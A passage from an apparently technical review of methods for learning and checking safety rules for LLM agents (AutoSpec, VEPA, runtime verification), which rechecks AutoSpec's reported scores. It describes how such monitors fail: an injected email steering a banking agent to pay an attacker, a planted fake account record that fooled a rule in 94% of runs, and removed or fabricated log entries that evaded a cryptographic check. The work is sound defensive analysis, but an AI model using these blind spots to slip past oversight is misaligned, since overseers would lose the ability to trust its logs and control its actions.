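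Neither paper includes a harmful set, and a small tolerance for errors doesn't make safe generation possible in general. In the example with even and odd numbers, suppose the generator may be wrong in a share β of its outputs, where β is less than one half. In each phase, the generator has run out of useful odd numbers, so nearly 1 − β or more of all its outputs so far must eventually be even numbers that still count as safe. The adversary waits for this point, then makes all those outputs harmful and starts the next phase. If this continues forever, the share of harmful outputs keeps returning to nearly 1 − β or more, which is over half.

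## Rules refined from 291 labelled agent traces

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists learning temporal formulas from agent traces marked safe or unsafe as a problem that is still open. AutoSpec, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026, attempts the easier task of editing safety rules that experts have already written so that they agree better with labelled traces. With only 291 traces from coding agents and household robots, it reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93.

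A few hundred traces can be enough for AutoSpec because people had already written the yes-or-no tests from which it builds its rules. Each rule applies to one event at a time, so it can't express the order of events unless one of its tests already does. The paper's error counts are inconsistent with its claim that the scores come from unseen traces.

### How AutoSpec repairs a rule

The yes-or-no tests are called predicates. Each is a short handwritten program that checks one property of an event, such as whether a command is destructive or whether a robot is near a danger zone. Each of the two domains has between 16 and 24 predicates. A rule combines predicates with "and" and "not", and a trace counts as unsafe if any rule matches any of its events.

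Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, supplied the starting rules and the basis of the predicate library. AutoSpec then repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to the labelled traces and collects the mistakes, which are unsafe traces that the rules missed and safe traces that they flagged.
2. It uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a method for learning logical rules from examples, to find the smallest combination of predicates that covers the missed traces and none of the false alarms.
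3. It turns these predicates into possible edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
4. It tests the edited rule sets on the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. The starting rule flags every network call. Nine of its false alarms are package-manager scripts, which download software for legitimate reasons, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. One unsafe script still gets through. It steals credentials and sends them out through a subprocess, which the network-call predicate doesn't recognise. ILP finds that two other predicates apply to this script, and AutoSpec adds a second rule that uses them. Together, the rules now flag

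(network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts an external host).

The score on the labelled traces never falls, and a limit on the number of rounds ensures the loop ends. But the loop can stop at a rule set that has no better neighbour, even if a much better set exists elsewhere. Ma and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that AutoSpec finds the best rules, and nothing in the method ensures identification in the limit.

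### The reported results

The code dataset has 191 traces. The 91 unsafe ones come from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risky code, and a language model generated the 100 safe ones. The robot dataset has 100 traces of simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, of which 52 are unsafe. People labelled each trace as a whole.

Precision is the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the method flags.

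| Method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: F1 | Robots: precision | Robots: recall | Robots: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
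| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The expert rules were too strict for code and too permissive for robots, where they missed 35 of the 52 unsafe traces. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues found that their rules stopped every hazardous task in their own SafeAgentBench tests. The two studies used different agents and measured different things, but the contrast suggests that the size of AutoSpec's improvement depends a lot on the starting rules and labels.

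The version without ILP ranks predicates by simple coverage statistics. It raised no false alarms but missed more than two thirds of the unsafe code traces. The language-model classifier did much better, although its prompt contained only five examples of each class. On the robot traces, it missed one more unsafe trace than AutoSpec did.

AutoSpec's rules are also easier to inspect than a classifier's decisions. Ten practitioners rated them 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for the classifier's explanations.

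### Checking the held-out scores

Ma and colleagues say that they refined the rules on one set of traces and measured these scores on a held-out set. The error counts can be used to check this, because dividing the number of missed traces by (1 − recall) gives the number of unsafe traces in the test. AutoSpec missed no unsafe code traces, so its total has to come from precision. With two false alarms, a precision of 0.960 means that it caught 48 unsafe traces, since 48/50 = 0.960.

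| Method | Code: missed | Code: false alarms | Code: unsafe traces implied | Robots: missed | Robots: false alarms | Robots: unsafe traces implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 1 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 0 | 52 |
| Language-model classifier | 12 | 0 | 38 | 4 | 9 | 52 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 26 | 0 | 38 | 26 | 0 | 52 |
| AutoSpec | 0 | 2 | 48 | 3 | 4 | 52 |

The robot dataset contains only 52 unsafe traces. If all of them were in the test set, none were left for refining the rules, so the robot scores can't come from the held-out test the paper describes. For code, AutoSpec's score seems to come from a different set of traces than the scores it beats. With 38 unsafe traces, its two false alarms would have given a precision of 0.950.

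The paper also reports F1 scores on the traces used for refinement. AutoSpec's final scores on those traces, 0.980 and 0.933, are exactly the same as its scores in the main comparison, so the main comparison most likely reports training scores for AutoSpec.

Ma and colleagues give better evidence in a separate experiment, where they refined the rules on 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%. F1 on the test traces was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, with recall of 0.917 and 0.889. These figures fit two misses among 24 unsafe code traces and two among 18 unsafe robot traces. With samples this small, the true miss rates could be as high as 24% and 31% at 95% confidence.

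Even with perfect recall on unseen code traces, the rules might still miss about one violation in 13 if the test included 38 violations, or one in 16 if it included 48. Rules that miss 7.6% of violations have about a 5% chance of catching all of 38 random ones, and rules that miss 6.1% have about the same chance of catching all of 48.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system more strictly, applying its rules to each new batch of events before the learner saw that batch's labels. The final F1 score was 0.76 on the agent benchmark ATBench and 0.86 on a mixture of three benchmarks, counting only events that the rules covered. The data differ from AutoSpec's, so the gap doesn't measure how far AutoSpec's scores are inflated.

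VEPA also keeps a new rule inactive until enough examples support it. Under the default settings, 13 examples are enough if there are no counterexamples. The system then estimates about a 50% chance that the rule's true error rate is below 5%. Requiring a 95% chance would take 58 examples.

### How much the predicates do

AutoSpec's rules ignore the order of events, so a rule set is a list of forbidden kinds of event. The predicates determine which kinds the rules can distinguish. Twenty-four predicates give 17,344 conditions that use up to three predicates, each with or without "not", and about 150 million pairs of these conditions. If some pair fits all the labels, the earlier PAC bound implies that about 220 random traces would be enough to choose a pair with at most 10% error. A dataset of AutoSpec's size can therefore be useful, though these traces came from benchmarks and a language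 model, not from a random sample of real use.

The predicates also suit these datasets unusually well. For the safe code traces, Ma and colleagues prompted the language model to produce harmless operations that would not trigger the security predicates. This didn't always work, since the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms, but it made the two classes easier to separate. In the robot data, a trace counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot approaches a danger zone without precautions or handles a fragile object with too much force. The library has predicates for being near a danger zone and for handling a fragile object.

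Wang and colleagues had also written their original rules for hazards in the same two benchmarks. AutoSpec's results therefore don't show how well it would handle a new kind of hazard that no predicate describes. If every predicate has the same value on a safe trace and an unsafe one, no edit to the rules can tell them apart. Ma and colleagues point out that such mistakes at least show where someone needs to write a new predicate.

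VEPA's experiments also suggest that much of its performance comes from describing events well. Its rules use fields such as the type of data, the recipient and whether the user authorised the action. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the same fields to RIPPER, a general rule learner from 1995, it reached an F1 of 0.79 on the mixed benchmarks. VEPA's more elaborate search reached 0.86.

Without suitable predicates, a learner can easily pick up an accidental pattern. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that must discover the relevant properties from raw data. In one game, a player crosses a frozen lake with three holes. From two successful runs and two falls, the learner concluded that the player must never move up. A player following this rule fell into a hole. With that run added, the learner produced a rule that correctly avoided two of the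 holes, but the player then fell into the third. The learner found the right rule only after this second fall. An agent handling real secrets can't safely learn through such failures.

### What happens to the read, send and clear rule

If the only predicates are "this event is a read", "this event is a send" and "this event is a clear", AutoSpec can forbid or permit each action, which gives eight possible rules. None of them is the read, send and clear rule, because r s and s r contain the same events and so always get the same label. The only way to prevent every leak while allowing reads is to forbid all sends.

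The paper is inconsistent about whether a rule can combine predicates from different events. Its definition requires all of a rule's predicates to hold on the same event, so the credential rule catches a script that reads credentials and contacts an outside host in a single call. If the agent did this in two calls, the rule wouldn't fire. In the worked example, however, the two predicates hold at different steps. Under this looser reading, AutoSpec could forbid any trace that contains both a read and a send, but it still couldn't take their order into account.

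A predicate that looks at earlier events would solve the problem. Suppose an engineer writes one that checks whether the agent is holding an uncleared secret. The rule is then "this event is a send, and the agent is holding a secret":

| Trace | Correct label | Forbid every send | Forbid a read and a send in one trace | Forbid a send while holding a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s s | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
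| s r | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| r s | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| r c s | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| r r s | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Ma and colleagues recommend this approach for rules that depend on history. But the engineer who writes the new predicate has to program the "clean" and "holding" states by hand, so AutoSpec only has to learn that sending is forbidden in one of them.

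The code experiments hardly test rules about order. Their traces average 1.4 events, with a minimum of one, so more than half must contain only a single event.

Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators to future work. Fionda, Ricca and colleagues have already used ILP to learn LTL formulas from finite traces, so the two approaches could perhaps be combined. For coding agents, *AgentGuard* (2026) instead derives guardrails from reviewed failures while keeping the context of the whole trace.

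### Information missing from the log

Even a learner that can express the right rule needs traces that record what the rule depends on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, shows how often traces lack this information. The researchers wrote five general rules themselves rather than learning them. Each rule required approval before some kind of risky action. When checked against recorded runs from existing benchmarks, the rules flagged about 70% of the successful attacks but also nearly 30% of harmless runs.

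Many of the false alarms occurred because the logs contained no approvals. In AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks, the user gives a single instruction and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. On such runs, "no transfer without approval" and "no transfers" give every trace the same label, so a learner couldn't tell the two rules apart. Approvals are much more common when the user stays involved. In more than half of the runs in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

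In two of the study's banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. One payment goes to a known supplier, and the other goes to an attacker whose account number appears only in an email. An alphabet of tool names alone is too coarse to distinguish the two runs. A rule that also checks whether the recipient appears in earlier account records can distinguish them. On the banking runs, this rule cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%.

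This extra information can be unreliable. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account record, the rule accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. Trusting only records returned by the agent's own lookups prevented this in their tests, without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

For the read, send and clear rule, the log must show whether the file was secret, whether the message left the organisation and whether the clear worked. Ordinary logs often omit these details. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a log may record a send without showing whether the content was protected, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that it may not show who authorised the recipient. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a very similar rule, which forbids outside network calls after access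 to certain data unless the data has been sanitised first. It proves that if a field the rule needs is missing from every relevant step, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however long the log is.

A learned rule also has to handle missing values safely. VEPA records them as "unknown", so a condition such as "the recipient is not external" holds for an unknown recipient unless the rule also excludes "unknown". A rule that permits uploads under this condition could allow data to be sent to any recipient recorded as "unknown".

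A log can also omit events, as in the earlier example of the missing clear. If it omits the read from r s instead, a reviewer who sees only the log will mark the leak as permitted. Cryptographic protection may not reveal the omission, because it can show that nobody altered the recorded entries without showing that the record is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed or fabricated 28 log entries. A cryptographic check on the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of the changes, while a separate log kept outside that software exposed all 28.
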